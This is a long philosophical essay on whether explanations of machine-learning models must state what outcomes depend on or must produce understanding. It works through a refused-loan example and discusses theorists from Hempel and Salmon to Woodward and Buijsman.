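# Causal and Psychological Accounts of Explanation, and Whether a Sense of Understanding Shows That a Machine-Learning Model Has Been Explained

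## What an explanation of a machine-learning model is, and two ways to judge it

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it turns inputs into outputs in general. A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Lenders, hospitals and employers use such models for decisions about people, who often want to know the reasons for those decisions. Research on how to tell them is called explainable AI, or XAI, but the aim predates the term. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its output, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.

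Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes any explanation a good one. Some hold that it has to say correctly what the outcome depends on, and others that it has to make someone understand. Most everyday explanations do both, so the choice between these standards seldom matters. It matters a good deal for machine-learning models, because an explanation of a model can easily meet one standard without the other.

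### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, and the screen gives the reason as "low income". She earns £22,000 a year, had half expected this, and feels that she understands the decision, but the refusal actually depended on her postcode.

An honest lender could make this mistake. Suppose nobody at the firm understands how the model works, so the staff use software that sums up its past decisions in a simple rule. Of 1,000 past applicants, the model refused the 200 who lived in certain postcodes, which it always refuses whatever else is on the form, and approved the other 800. Because poor households are concentrated in those postcodes, 180 of the 200 earned under £25,000, compared with only 40 of the 800. The rule "refuse anyone earning under £25,000" therefore agrees with the model on 940 of the 1,000 applicants (180 refusals and 760 approvals), and with a 94 per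 cent match it appears to be a success.

The explanation is still wrong about her. We can show this with an intervention, which means setting one factor to a chosen value while holding the others fixed. If we raise her income to £60,000 and keep her address the same, the model still refuses her. If we instead keep her income the same and move her across the river, it approves her. The refusal is counterfactually dependent on her postcode, meaning that a different postcode would have changed the outcome, and does not depend on her income.

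Martens and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an explanation of a credit decision names "employment stability" although the model does not use it. American rules forbid this. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, requires a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, whether or not the applicant finds those reasons satisfying. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB does consider the reader when it says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

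### Feeling, ability and accuracy

The applicant has a sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped why something is so, but she lacks understanding as an ability, which is being able to predict, control or correctly answer what-if questions about a thing. If asked what would have happened on twice the salary, she will wrongly say that the lender would have approved her, and she may take a second job because she believes this. The explanation itself is inaccurate, and would be even if nobody had read it.

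Ylikoski (2009) argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding is an ability, and that the feeling of understanding is separate from it. People judge whether someone understands a machine by what she can do with it, and the more kinds of failure she can repair, the better she understands it. The feeling helps people decide when they know enough to stop looking, but it can be wrong. The applicant has this feeling too early, so she asks no further questions.

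Suppose a broker has sent hundreds of applications to the same lender but has never seen any explanation of its model. She can predict with fair success which applications the lender will refuse, but if asked how, she says she is guessing. Psychologists have observed something similar in the laboratory. In a task by Berry and Broadbent, which *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions* describes, participants ran a simulated sugar factory, choosing the size of the workforce on each trial to try to produce 9,000 tons. Output depended on the previous trial's output, the current workforce and a small random error, but the experimenters did not tell participants this. Participants got better at controlling output with practice, but Augusto (2011) reports in *Unconscious knowledge* that their ability to describe what they were doing did not improve to match.

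Strictly, that result shows that the participants lacked a description, and it leaves open what they felt. Augusto's example of blindsight is a closer case: a patient who has no conscious sight of a cross on a screen identifies it correctly when forced to guess. Psychologists still disagree about how much unconscious knowledge there is, and Augusto lists inflexibility among its marks, meaning that performance collapses when experimenters change the task. The broker might likewise be lost when the lender redraws its map. Ylikoski measures understanding by the range of questions a person can answer, so by that measure she has some understanding, but not much.

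An explanation can also be accurate without helping anyone understand the model. If the lender printed out every weight in the model (the numbers that training has set) and every step of arithmetic between the application form and the refusal, the printout would be accurate and complete, but the applicant could do nothing with it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe experts in the same position. The experts have a complete description of a network that recognises images and can inspect any part of it, yet neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how it works. They can point to the weights and the elementary operations, but they cannot otherwise say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

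### What there is to explain

The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and a request to "explain the model" can refer to any of several. The applicant wants an explanation of a single prediction, the model's decision to refuse her. An auditor is more likely to want an explanation of the model's overall behaviour, across all possible applicants. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, follows the usual practice of calling methods for single predictions local and methods for the whole model global. Páez also points out that most philosophical theories of explanation deal with particular facts or events, which makes them hard to apply to the auditor's question.

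An economist might care about neither and ask what the model has picked up about the world, such as why borrowers in that postcode repay less often. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, count structures in the data as something to be explained in their own right. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish an applicant's question of why the system denied her credit from her question of why she is not creditworthy. The answers can be entirely different. The postcode may fully explain the refusal without causing anyone to default. Perhaps a factory closed nearby, and the postcode is only correlated with having lost a job there. A model can predict well with only a reliable proxy for the cause. Martens and colleagues say that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

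They add that a lender's system usually contains more than the model, such as blacklists, or business rules that turn a score into a decision. If a blacklist caused the refusal, even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model's score would be a wrong explanation of the refusal.

A person can understand an explanation without understanding the model, as the applicant did with "low income." *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses this distinction to criticize the usual user tests, which check whether people can predict the model's behavior or catch its errors, but not whether they understood the explanation as its makers intended.

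### The kinds of explanation on offer

A model is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow how it gets from one to the other. Schuster and Boge attribute this mainly to size, since nobody can keep millions of numbers in mind at once, and to the numbers having no meaning of their own. A model can therefore be opaque even if nothing about it is secret. Páez argues that nobody can verify the weights of a deep network, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. That is a problem for someone trying to infer the weights from outside. Someone who has the model file can read the weights directly, but usually will not understand the model any better for it.

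A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a person or program produces after the model has run, separately from the model's own computation. One of the most common kinds is the feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in a prediction, such as minus 0.6 for postcode and zero for income. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, calculate these numbers by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

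A surrogate model, such as the £25,000 rule, is a simpler model that imitates an opaque one and that people see in its place. Páez writes the aim as M(x) ≈ f(x), where f is the opaque model, M the simple one and x any input. The formula compares only outputs, not how M reaches them, so M can match f 94 per cent of the time and still give the wrong reason. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, adds that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. A surrogate that is simpler than its model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

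Language models can write out reasoning steps before giving an answer. Readers may take these steps as an explanation of the answer, although they need not be the steps that produced it. Other researchers instead study a model's internals, trying to work out what its parts do. They call this mechanistic interpretability, and Schuster and Boge see it as taking seriously the demand that an explanation lay out causes and mechanisms. In the technical literature, faithfulness means how accurately an explanation of any of these kinds describes what produced the output, and testing for it is a research field of its own.

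### The causal and the psychological account

On the causal account, an explanation succeeds if it correctly states what the thing being explained depends on, whether or not anyone understands it. "Low income" fails this test, and would fail even if every applicant found it helpful. James Woodward's theory, which defines causes through interventions, is a leading version of this account. On the psychological account, an explanation succeeds if it produces understanding in an audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* traces one root of this idea to philosophers who started from how people explain things to each other. Henk de Regt has developed a version for science.

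The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected to the psychological account. In a 1984 passage that Mulder quotes in *Explanation, Understanding, and Subjectivity*, Salmon imagined a person perfectly content to explain storms by falling barometer readings. That person has still not explained the storm, because weather conditions produce it, not the barometer. Salmon also described people who rejected the explanations of general relativity because they could not picture a curved space-time. The causal account has a different problem, which is that a printout of a model's weights can be entirely accurate and still be of no use to the person who asked for an explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports both problems from work on software that flags fake reviews. Users were liable to find explanations drawn from the model's internals opaque or arbitrary, and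 it was uncertain how the explanations that worked for them related to what the model had done.

Salmon's distinction between ontic and epistemic conceptions of explanation is the nearest that philosophers already have to the distinction between causal and psychological accounts, but the two only partly match. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon describes the ontic conception as the view that explaining an event means fitting it into patterns that exist in the objective world, which is close to the causal account. On the epistemic conception, in the classic form that Carl Hempel gave it, an explanation is an argument showing that the event was to be expected. This is not a psychological account, because an argument's soundness does not depend on how anyone feels about it. Hempel himself warned that an answer can satisfy the questioner and still be inadequate for science.

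The loan example shows how the two conceptions differ. The model refused 180 of the 220 past applicants who earned under £25,000, or 82 per cent. Someone who knew the applicant's income and nothing about postcodes could argue, from true premises, that a refusal was to be expected. On the ontic conception that argument explains nothing, because income did not help produce the refusal. Radioactive decay is the opposite case. An atom's decay at a given moment may be very improbable even though physicists know the statistical law that governs it. Hempel declined to count an account as an explanation if it makes the event improbable, whereas Salmon accepts such an account. Gim (2023), in *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited*, finds that philosophers have since used the labels "ontic" and "epistemic" for three disputes: what makes something explanatory, whether an explanation is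 a thing in the world or a representation of it, and how to grade explanations. A philosopher can be on the ontic side of one dispute and the epistemic side of another.

Jaegwon Kim distinguished two views of what a person grasps when she understands why something happened. Explanatory internalists hold that she grasps logical relations among the contents of her own beliefs, while explanatory externalists hold that she grasps a real relation in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) names Hempel as Kim's standard example of an internalist and notes that Kim's distinction divides accounts of explanation differently from Salmon's. The causal account fits externalism, but externalism is broader, because Kim also accepted explanations based on non-causal dependence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)*. Externalism is also compatible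 with the psychological account, since one can consistently hold that an explanation must produce understanding and that the understanding must be a grasp of something outside the mind. Kim himself thought it a deep mistake to leave understanding out of a theory of explanation, since people want explanations in order to understand.

The word "psychological" causes more confusion than either pair of labels, because it covers both the feeling of understanding and the ability. If understanding is the feeling, "low income" succeeded, and Hempel's and Salmon's complaints apply. If it is the ability, "low income" fails on the psychological account too, because the applicant now gets her what-if questions wrong, and the complaints mostly don't apply. Much of the dispute depends on which of these a writer means. Ylikoski takes understanding to consist of knowledge about relations of dependence, and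 on that reading "low income" fails on both accounts. The accounts still differ on the printout, which is completely accurate but doesn't enable her to do anything. They may also differ on the £25,000 rule, which lets the lender's staff predict the model's decisions correctly 94 times in 100 but misleads them about every refusal.

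## The view that an explanation must say what the outcome depends on

Most modern versions of the causal account began as attempts to repair Hempel's theory of explanation. Hempel wanted a standard that did not depend on whether the questioner was satisfied. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, he described myths as filling gaps in people's knowledge, and he required scientific explanations to rest on theories that anyone can test. A myth may satisfy someone who asks why the crops failed, but it does not meet that requirement. Hempel also criticized explanations that work by making strange things seem ordinary, writing that "familiarity breeds content, but no insight" (quoted in Hu, 2021, *Hempel on scientific understanding*).

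Hempel's own standard was logical. In *The Logic of Explanation* (1948), he and Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is an argument whose conclusion states what is to be explained. The premises must be true and testable, the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". For example, we can explain why a gas expanded by citing the fact that it was heated under constant pressure and the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* contrasts this law with Hempel's example of a generalisation that is true only by accident. Even if every member of the Greensbury school board in 1964 was bald, that does not explain why any one of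 them was.

### A sound argument can fail to explain

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow about 20 metres long when the sun is 27 degrees above the horizon. We can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this calculation explains why the shadow is that long. But we can also use the same angle and law to calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length. This reversed argument meets Hempel's conditions, because its premises are true and it needs the law. Yet hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 20 metres long.

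Hempel answered cases like this with the example of a pendulum 100 centimetres long, which takes two seconds to complete a full swing. One law connects the length with the period, so we can calculate either from the other. People accept the length as an explanation of the period more readily than the reverse, and Hempel thought this was because they are used to causal explanations. Since he held that some explanations are not causal, he thought the preference proved little. Hu extends the reply to the flagpole. Someone who asks why the builders made it 10 metres high wants a cause, but someone with a purely geometrical question could accept the shadow as an answer.

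However, the two directions differ in a way that has nothing to do with habit. Cutting the pole in half shortens the shadow to 10 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end doesn't change the pole's height. Similarly, shortening the pendulum's string makes it swing faster, but slowing the swing by taking the pendulum to the Moon doesn't change the string's length.

Requiring the explaining facts to come first would not help, because in Salmon's barometer case they do. If a storm follows every sharp drop in the barometer, we can deduce from a sharp drop this morning that a storm is coming. But pushing the needle down by hand would not cause a storm, and smashing the barometer would not prevent one.

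In another of Salmon's examples, a man named John Jones takes birth control pills. No man who takes birth control pills gets pregnant, so John Jones does not get pregnant. The argument is sound, but his not getting pregnant does not depend on the pills. Hu suggests that Hempel could deny that the generalisation about pills is a genuine law. This reply is incomplete, because Hempel never found a satisfactory way to tell laws from other true generalisations, a problem he called "highly recalcitrant".

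The explanation of the refused loan can go wrong in the same way. The lender's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, so it also refuses everyone from those postcodes who earns under £25,000. The applicant fits that description. If we treat the model's fixed behaviour as a law of nature, we have a sound argument that she would be refused, and it cites her income as a reason, even though her income made no more difference to the outcome than John Jones's pills did to his.

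### Probabilities, processes and histories

Salmon first tried to use probabilities to exclude irrelevant factors from explanations. A factor is statistically relevant to an outcome if the outcome is more or less probable with the factor than without it. A man's probability of getting pregnant is zero whether or not he takes birth control pills, so the pills are not part of the explanation of why he doesn't get pregnant.

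Income is also irrelevant on Salmon's method, even though the lender refused low earners far more often than other applicants. The method requires us to keep dividing the applicants until no further factor makes a difference. Once we divide them by postcode, income makes no difference, because postcode determines every decision.

That verdict is right, but probabilities cannot show the direction of causation, which was also missing from the flagpole case. Suppose low pressure causes both the barometer's drop and the storm. Now suppose instead the barometer's drop causes the low pressure, which causes the storm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a common cause and a chain of this kind imply the same pattern of statistical relevance, so we could not tell from records of pressures, readings and storms which was true.

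By 1984 Salmon had turned from statistics to physical processes. A causal process, in his sense, can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because if we dent its edge by holding something in the light, the dent disappears as soon as the shadow moves on. When two causal processes meet and both come away changed, as billiard balls do, Salmon called the meeting a causal interaction. For Salmon, to explain an event is to trace the processes and interactions that led up to it, so the barometer does not explain the storm, because no such process runs from one to the other.

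Tracing processes, however, brings back the problem of relevance. A cue ball can carry blue chalk as well as momentum into a collision, but only the momentum affects where the next ball goes. An opaque model raises the same problem on a larger scale. It carries the applicant's income through every step of the calculation, along with everything else on her form. Someone who followed all the signals would find income among them and still not know whether it made any difference to the refusal.

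The philosopher David Lewis based his account of causation on difference-making. Roughly, he held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. In his 1986 essay "Causal Explanation", he proposed that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash may have an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver in its history, and mentioning any of these partly explains the crash. By this standard, "your postcode" gives a small piece of correct information about the history of the refusal, while "low income" gives misinformation.

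### Woodward's test

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation Invariance Intervention*, requires an explanation to show both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would change if the conditions changed in various ways. Someone who has such an explanation can answer what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. We asked such questions when we considered sawing the flagpole in half and pushing down the barometer needle.

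The answers are only as good as the changes we imagine, so Woodward defines the right kind of change with care. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, quotes the definition from Woodward's 2003 book. Let X be the income that the model receives, Y its decision, and I the action of a tester who types a new income into a copy of the applicant's form. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

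1. I causes X. The typing really does change the income on the form.
2. I works as a switch. At certain values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes, so the typed figure replaces whatever her employer pays her.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. The typing must not also alter the postcode, or prompt a member of staff to step in.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that reaches Y by a path avoiding X. A tester who raised the income only on forms with favourable postcodes would break this condition.

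A real pay rise often changes more than the applicant's income. If she takes a better job in another city, her postcode changes too, so a later approval would not show that the decision depended on her income.

Woodward uses this notion of an intervention to define a direct cause. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. Each of the four conditions above for an intervention uses the word "cause", so the definition does not reduce causation to something simpler, but it does show what would have to happen in an experiment for a causal claim to be true.

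Woodward also asks less than Hempel did in one respect. The generalisation in an explanation must be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on the factors it mentions, but it need not be a law that holds everywhere. The £25,000 rule is not invariant, because it stops holding as soon as we intervene on income.

### The loan in numbers

Suppose the model gives each application a score by adding 0.2 if the income is low and 0.7 if the postcode is on its list, and refuses if the score is above 0.5. The applicant has a low income and a listed postcode, so she scores 0.9. There are only four kinds of application:

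| Income | Postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Listed | 0.9 | Refused |
| Higher | Listed | 0.7 | Refused |
| Low | Not listed | 0.2 | Approved |
| Higher | Not listed | 0 | Approved |

If we raise only her income, the score falls to 0.7 and the model still refuses her. Changing only her postcode lowers the score to 0.2 and the model approves her, so the refusal depends on her postcode and not on her income.

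The score, however, depends on both income and postcode. If the question is why she scored 0.9, low income is part of the right answer, and a feature attribution of 0.2 for income and 0.7 for postcode is exactly correct. The same attribution would mislead a reader who took those numbers as shares in the refusal. That reader would conclude that income was responsible for about a fifth of the refusal, when it was responsible for none of it.

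Suppose a different lender's model refuses any applicant whose income is low or whose debt is high, and both are true of one applicant. Philosophers call this overdetermination. We could test what the refusal depends on by changing one factor, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. Raising her income would not change it, because her debt would still be high, and clearing her debt would not change it either, because her income would still be low. By this test the refusal depends on neither factor, which cannot be right, because no other factor went into the decision.

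The remedy is to intervene on more than one factor. If we raise her income and clear her debt together, the model approves her, so the refusal does depend on the pair. We can also show that each factor matters. If we clear only the debt, the model still refuses her, but if we then raise her income while keeping the debt cleared, it approves her. So income does make a difference, though this didn't show while she had the debt. Reversing the order shows that debt makes a difference too.

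This repair needs a limit, or it would find causes where there are none. A third lender, for example, might refuse only applicants with both a low income and a high debt, so its model approves an applicant with a low income and no debt. If we were free to give her a large debt, her income would then make a difference to the decision, and we might conclude that her low income helped to cause her approval. Woodward blocks this conclusion by adopting the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's restriction that resetting the other factors must not itself change the actual outcome. We can therefore clear the debt of the doubly disqualified applicant, because the model still refuses her, but we can't give the approved applicant a large debt, because that alone gets her refused. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about the exact restriction that more complicated rules require.

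For the applicant with two disqualifying facts, low income and debt, "low income" is a true reason, but she could earn more and be refused again. To answer her what-if questions correctly, she also needs to know about the debt, and that either fact alone is enough for a refusal. The interventionist form of the causal account therefore requires more than identifying one true cause. It favours explanations that show how the outcome depends on several factors together.

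### Whether neural networks are explainable already

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple arithmetic units, are already explainable on the standard philosophical accounts. Many people call a real model unexplainable because it may have millions of weights instead of the two in this example, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think this is a mistake.

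Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. It chooses among four grades, and it agreed with experts 77 per cent of the time in testing and 90 per cent in clinical use. To explain one of its grades in Hempel's way, we deduce the grade from the numbers that make up the image, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that it outputs the most probable class. Hempel also had a statistical model for outcomes that the premises make probable but not certain. With it, we can cite the training procedure and training images to explain why the network is usually accurate. To explain a grade in Salmon's way, we trace the signals from layer to layer. Erasmus and colleagues add the "new mechanist" account, on which an explanation describes the parts of a system and what they do, from set-up to finish.

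Explaining a network does not get harder in principle as the network grows. If we replace one law in a deduction with twenty laws that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. But understanding depends on who is trying to understand. Erasmus and colleagues write that "you can explain things you cannot understand". In such cases, they argue, people lack interpretation, the process of using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand.

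Some interpretations simplify a network without introducing any error. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. For positive inputs alone, the simpler rule "output the input" is exactly right. Other interpretations only approximate the network, and how much error they may contain is a separate question.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that showing that an account of a network fits Hempel's model achieves little, because some arguments that fit the model are poor explanations. Erasmus and colleagues partly accept this objection. They discuss table salt that dissolves after someone has put a hex on it, and say that adding the hex to the premises makes the explanation worse, but that it is still an explanation. By the same reasoning, an argument that cites the applicant's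 postcode along with her income, which made no difference, would still explain why she was refused.

Woodward's account would support their claim better, but they set it aside because he wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying" than those on the older accounts. They think this concerns how good an explanation is, not whether something is explainable. But for Woodward, an explanation is deeper if it answers more what-if questions, whether or not it satisfies an audience. A full printout of the weights does very well by that measure, because anyone with a computer and enough time could change an entry on the form, redo the arithmetic and read off the new decision. This would separate the effect of income from that of postcode, which Hempel's argument and Salmon's tracing both failed to do. The claim that networks are explainable can therefore be defended against Räz's complaint,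 provided "explainable" means only that a correct account exists and someone could produce it.

### Too many causes

A complete account of what led to an output would cover the model, the training process, the training data and how people produced each of these. Räz would still not call it an explanation, because nobody can take all of that in. For Räz, an explanation must be grounded in facts and also graspable, at least in principle, by someone with the right training or guidance.

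Woodward's theory has a related difficulty. Franklin-Hall (2016) points out in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that if the best explanation answers the most what-if questions, detailed low-level explanations seem bound to be better than short high-level ones, because they mention more of what the outcome depends on. The printout would then explain the refusal better than "your postcode is on the list", which is hard to believe.

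Lewis offers a partial reply. On his view, an explanation gives some information about a causal history, so a short one can be correct without being complete. We still have to choose which information to give, and philosophers appeal to contrast because different contrasts pick out different parts of the same causal history. Räz borrows the question of why Adam ate the apple. If we ask why Adam ate it rather than someone else, a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If we ask why he ate the apple rather than the pie, the answer might be that he is watching his diet.

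For the applicant, the natural contrast is between refusal and approval by the model as it stands. Her income is then irrelevant in the first lender's case, because no change to it would have led to approval. Nearly everything in the printout is also irrelevant as long as we hold the model fixed, so the part of the history that answers her question is only a line long, though the whole may be enormous.

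Contrastive questions can also be too narrow. Räz observes that when we ask which change to an application would have reversed the decision, we take the model for granted. The applicant might do better to ask why the lender uses a model that penalises postcodes, or whether another model would have approved her. An open question such as "why did I get this decision?" allows her to challenge the model as well.

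On the causal account, the audience's interests decide which contrast to use, and so which question is being asked, but they don't decide the answer. Once the applicant has asked why the first lender's model refused her instead of approving her, nobody's preferences can make "low income" the right answer. Räz likewise distinguishes between letting context determine what someone is asking and letting it determine which answers are true.

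Franklin-Hall's difficulty partly remains even with the contrast fixed, because we could still add the individual weights to the explanation and so answer further questions about what would have happened with slightly different weights. The interventionist test identifies wrong reasons and irrelevant ones, but it does not by itself determine when to stop adding relevant ones. If "too much" means more than a person can take in, a defender of the causal account can either follow Erasmus and colleagues in saying that an unmanageable explanation is still an explanation, or follow Räz in making graspability a second requirement.

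### Whether a mathematical function has causes

Buijsman argues that the entries on a form do not, strictly speaking, cause the model's output, although we have talked so far as if they do. Engineers train a model by fitting a mathematical function to data, and people want the behaviour of this function explained. The model is also a piece of software, and the same software can run on many machines without being identical to any of them. Electrical events in a chip do cause one another, but they belong to the particular machine that carries out the calculation. If the model is abstract, nothing in it causes anything, and Salmon's account, which Erasmus and colleagues applied to the mammogram network, does not apply.

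Buijsman proposes keeping Woodward's test without requiring that the dependence be causal. The output still depends on the input, since a different input could have given a different output, and each of the four conditions on interventions has a non-causal counterpart. We set an input to a new value, which then depends on nothing else. The change can reach the output only through the function, and we can take care that nothing else changes with it. Computer scientists who build tools for explaining models already borrow the mathematics of causal inference, and Buijsman thinks his argument justifies this. The same reasoning covers changes to a model's internal parts, on which researchers also experiment.

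Without causation, however, the flagpole problem returns, because equations can be solved in either direction. The first lender's model refuses all applicants from listed postcodes and nobody else, so we can deduce from a refusal that the applicant's postcode is on the list, just as we deduced the height of the pole from its shadow. Some software deliberately works backwards in this way, starting from the decision an applicant wants and finding the smallest change to her application that would produce it. But the model's refusal does not explain why an applicant lives where she does.

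Buijsman gets the missing direction of dependence from the order of the program's steps. Any machine that runs the model needs the input before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output while the program runs would not change the input. This is a reasonable answer, but Buijsman accepts that the direction then comes from causation in actual machines.

For a single decision, the dispute makes little practical difference. The applicant's refusal was an event produced by a particular computer on a particular day, and the figures on her form were among its causes. As long as the computer works properly, what-if questions about the machine and about the function have the same answers. The answers can differ when the computer has a fault. Suppose a memory fault turns an approval into a refusal. The function still gives "approve" for her application, so only a causal account of the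 machine can explain the letter she receives.

Other questions about models do seem to have purely mathematical answers. Suppose 30 per cent of borrowers in one group default on their loans and 10 per cent in another. A model correctly flags 90 per cent of the defaulters in each group and correctly clears 90 per cent of everyone else. It will then flag 34 per cent of the first group (27 defaulters and 7 others in every 100) and 18 per cent of the second (9 defaulters and 9 others). Arithmetic seems to explain why the model flags the first group almost twice as often even though it is equally accurate for both. Given those default rates, no change to the code could close the gap while keeping that accuracy in both groups.

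Buijsman discusses a general theorem of this kind about measures of fairness and calls the result an explanation by constraint. The theorem is not about any particular program, so the order of steps in a program cannot determine the direction of the explanation. He concludes that different explanations get their direction from different sources. To cover such cases, a defender of the causal account has to let "depends on" include mathematical dependence. Buijsman counts Woodward among the philosophers who have suggested widening the theory this way.

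## The view that an explanation must produce understanding

The causal account rules out wrong reasons for a refusal, but it does not specify how much of a correct explanation to give or whether anyone must be able to follow it. Hempel and the other logical empiricists left such questions to psychology. De Regt recounts that they regarded understanding as a subjective state and studied only the logic of explanation. Ylikoski complains that philosophers kept neglecting the mental side of explanation for far too long, on the "lame excuse" that it was too subjective.

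### Why the audience might matter

Explaining is something people do, usually for somebody else and for a purpose. Keil and Wilson (2000) point out in *Explanation and Cognition* that this purpose need not be prediction. Relatives at a funeral try to explain how the seemingly disparate sides of the dead person fitted together, though they have nothing left to predict. Someone new to cricket asks a fan about the finer points so that she can follow the next match. In both cases the explanation is meant to change how someone thinks, so it seems odd to call it a success if nobody's thinking has changed. A causal theorist can answer that a thing's purpose need not be part of what makes it correct, since a map made for finding one's way can be accurate even if nobody uses it.

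That answer is harder to accept for the printout of a model's weights, which produces no understanding even in people who read it. Lombrozo's *Explanation* describes experiments in which Waskan and colleagues tested whether people would call something like this an explanation. Participants read about a scientist's model of how distant galaxies produce gamma-ray bursts. Some read that people could understand the model, some that people might one day understand it, and some that it was too complex for anyone ever to understand. The first group was the most willing to call the model an explanation.

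A second experiment tested memory. Participants read an article about such a model and later had to say whether the article had contained a sentence stating that the model explained the bursts. There was no such sentence, but more than 80 per cent of those who had read about an intelligible model wrongly remembered one, compared with about 50 per cent in each of the other groups. Working scientists made fewer mistakes but showed the same pattern.

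Lombrozo notes that the article about the intelligible model also reported that the scientist had found large-scale patterns in it, and that participants may have been responding to those patterns. The experiments also show only how people use a word, and people might use it loosely. But the results count against the idea that understanding has nothing to do with explanation as people ordinarily think of it.

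Another argument for considering the audience is that any event has a great many causes. Keil and Wilson imagine someone asking why Aunt Edna became giddy at Thanksgiving dinner. The fermenting of grapes in France and the effect of alcohol on her brain were both causes, but neither is a satisfactory answer. The family wants to know what led her to drink so much wine. Keil and Wilson admit that nobody yet knows how to specify why only some causal links suit an explanation. A causal theorist can treat this as a choice of contrast, but Franklin-Hall's difficulty remains, and the obvious place to stop adding detail is where the listener can take in no more.

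### The feeling as the mark of an explanation

The psychologists William Brewer, Clark Chinn and Ala Samarapungavan proposed in 1998 that an explanation is an account that provides a conceptual framework for a phenomenon and gives the reader or hearer a feeling of understanding. The framework has to go beyond the phenomenon, connect different parts of the world and show how the phenomenon follows from the framework. If a child tells her brother that it gets dark because the sun goes to sleep behind the hills, as people do in their beds, and he feels that he understands, her account is probably an explanation in this sense, although it is false.

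Brewer and his colleagues treat the quality of an explanation as a separate matter. They think that people in everyday life judge explanations by their empirical accuracy, scope, consistency, simplicity and plausibility, and that scientists also look for precision, formal statement and fruitfulness.

On this view, a feeling of understanding can make an otherwise suitable account an explanation, whether or not the account is true. The feeling alone is not enough, since a drug that made people feel enlightened would not explain anything. Few philosophers accept even this limited role for the feeling. Brewer and his colleagues wanted to describe what children, adults and scientists treat as explanations, so their description had to include false ones.

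Alison Gopnik, also a psychologist, asked in the same year what the feeling is for, and compared it to an orgasm. She thinks people have a mental system for working out the causes of things, and a drive to use it. She calls the feelings that go with it "hmm" and "aha". Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* describes "hmm" as the curiosity that starts a search and "aha" as the pleasure of finding an explanation. Gopnik goes further than Brewer in holding that what we usually think of as explanation is the feeling that comes when the drive is satisfied.

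The comparison also allows for mistakes, since someone can have the "aha" without having found a cause, just as sex can be pleasurable without leading to conception. The drive could still have evolved if it led to real discoveries often enough. This gives us some reason to expect the feeling to accompany the truth in general, but not in any particular case. De Regt and the philosopher J. D. Trout later disputed whether the feeling is good evidence of understanding.

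### An act, or an answer to a question

Philosophers whose accounts of explanation include an audience have mostly started from questions rather than feelings. Hempel and Oppenheim also started from questions, as Sintonen observes in *Explanation*. They said that to explain is to answer a why-question, but then made no use of questions in their analysis.

In a 1983 book, Peter Achinstein made the act of explaining the basic notion. Roughly, a speaker explains something by saying words intended to make it understandable, and does this by getting the audience to know that the words correctly answer their question. If a clerk tells the applicant "your postcode is on our list" so that she will understand the refusal, he is explaining it. If he says the same words to a colleague checking the file for errors, he may only be reporting a fact. Achinstein concluded that every explanation is pragmatic,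 meaning tied to speakers, audiences and purposes. *Peter Achinstein and the Pragmatic Character of Explanation* defends Hempel against this, arguing that Achinstein fails to undermine the distinction between pragmatic and non-pragmatic explanations.

The two sides are partly theorising about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that the standard models were meant to cover only explanations of why things happen, not explanations of what a word means or how to bake a pie. A theory of acts of explaining has to cover all of these.

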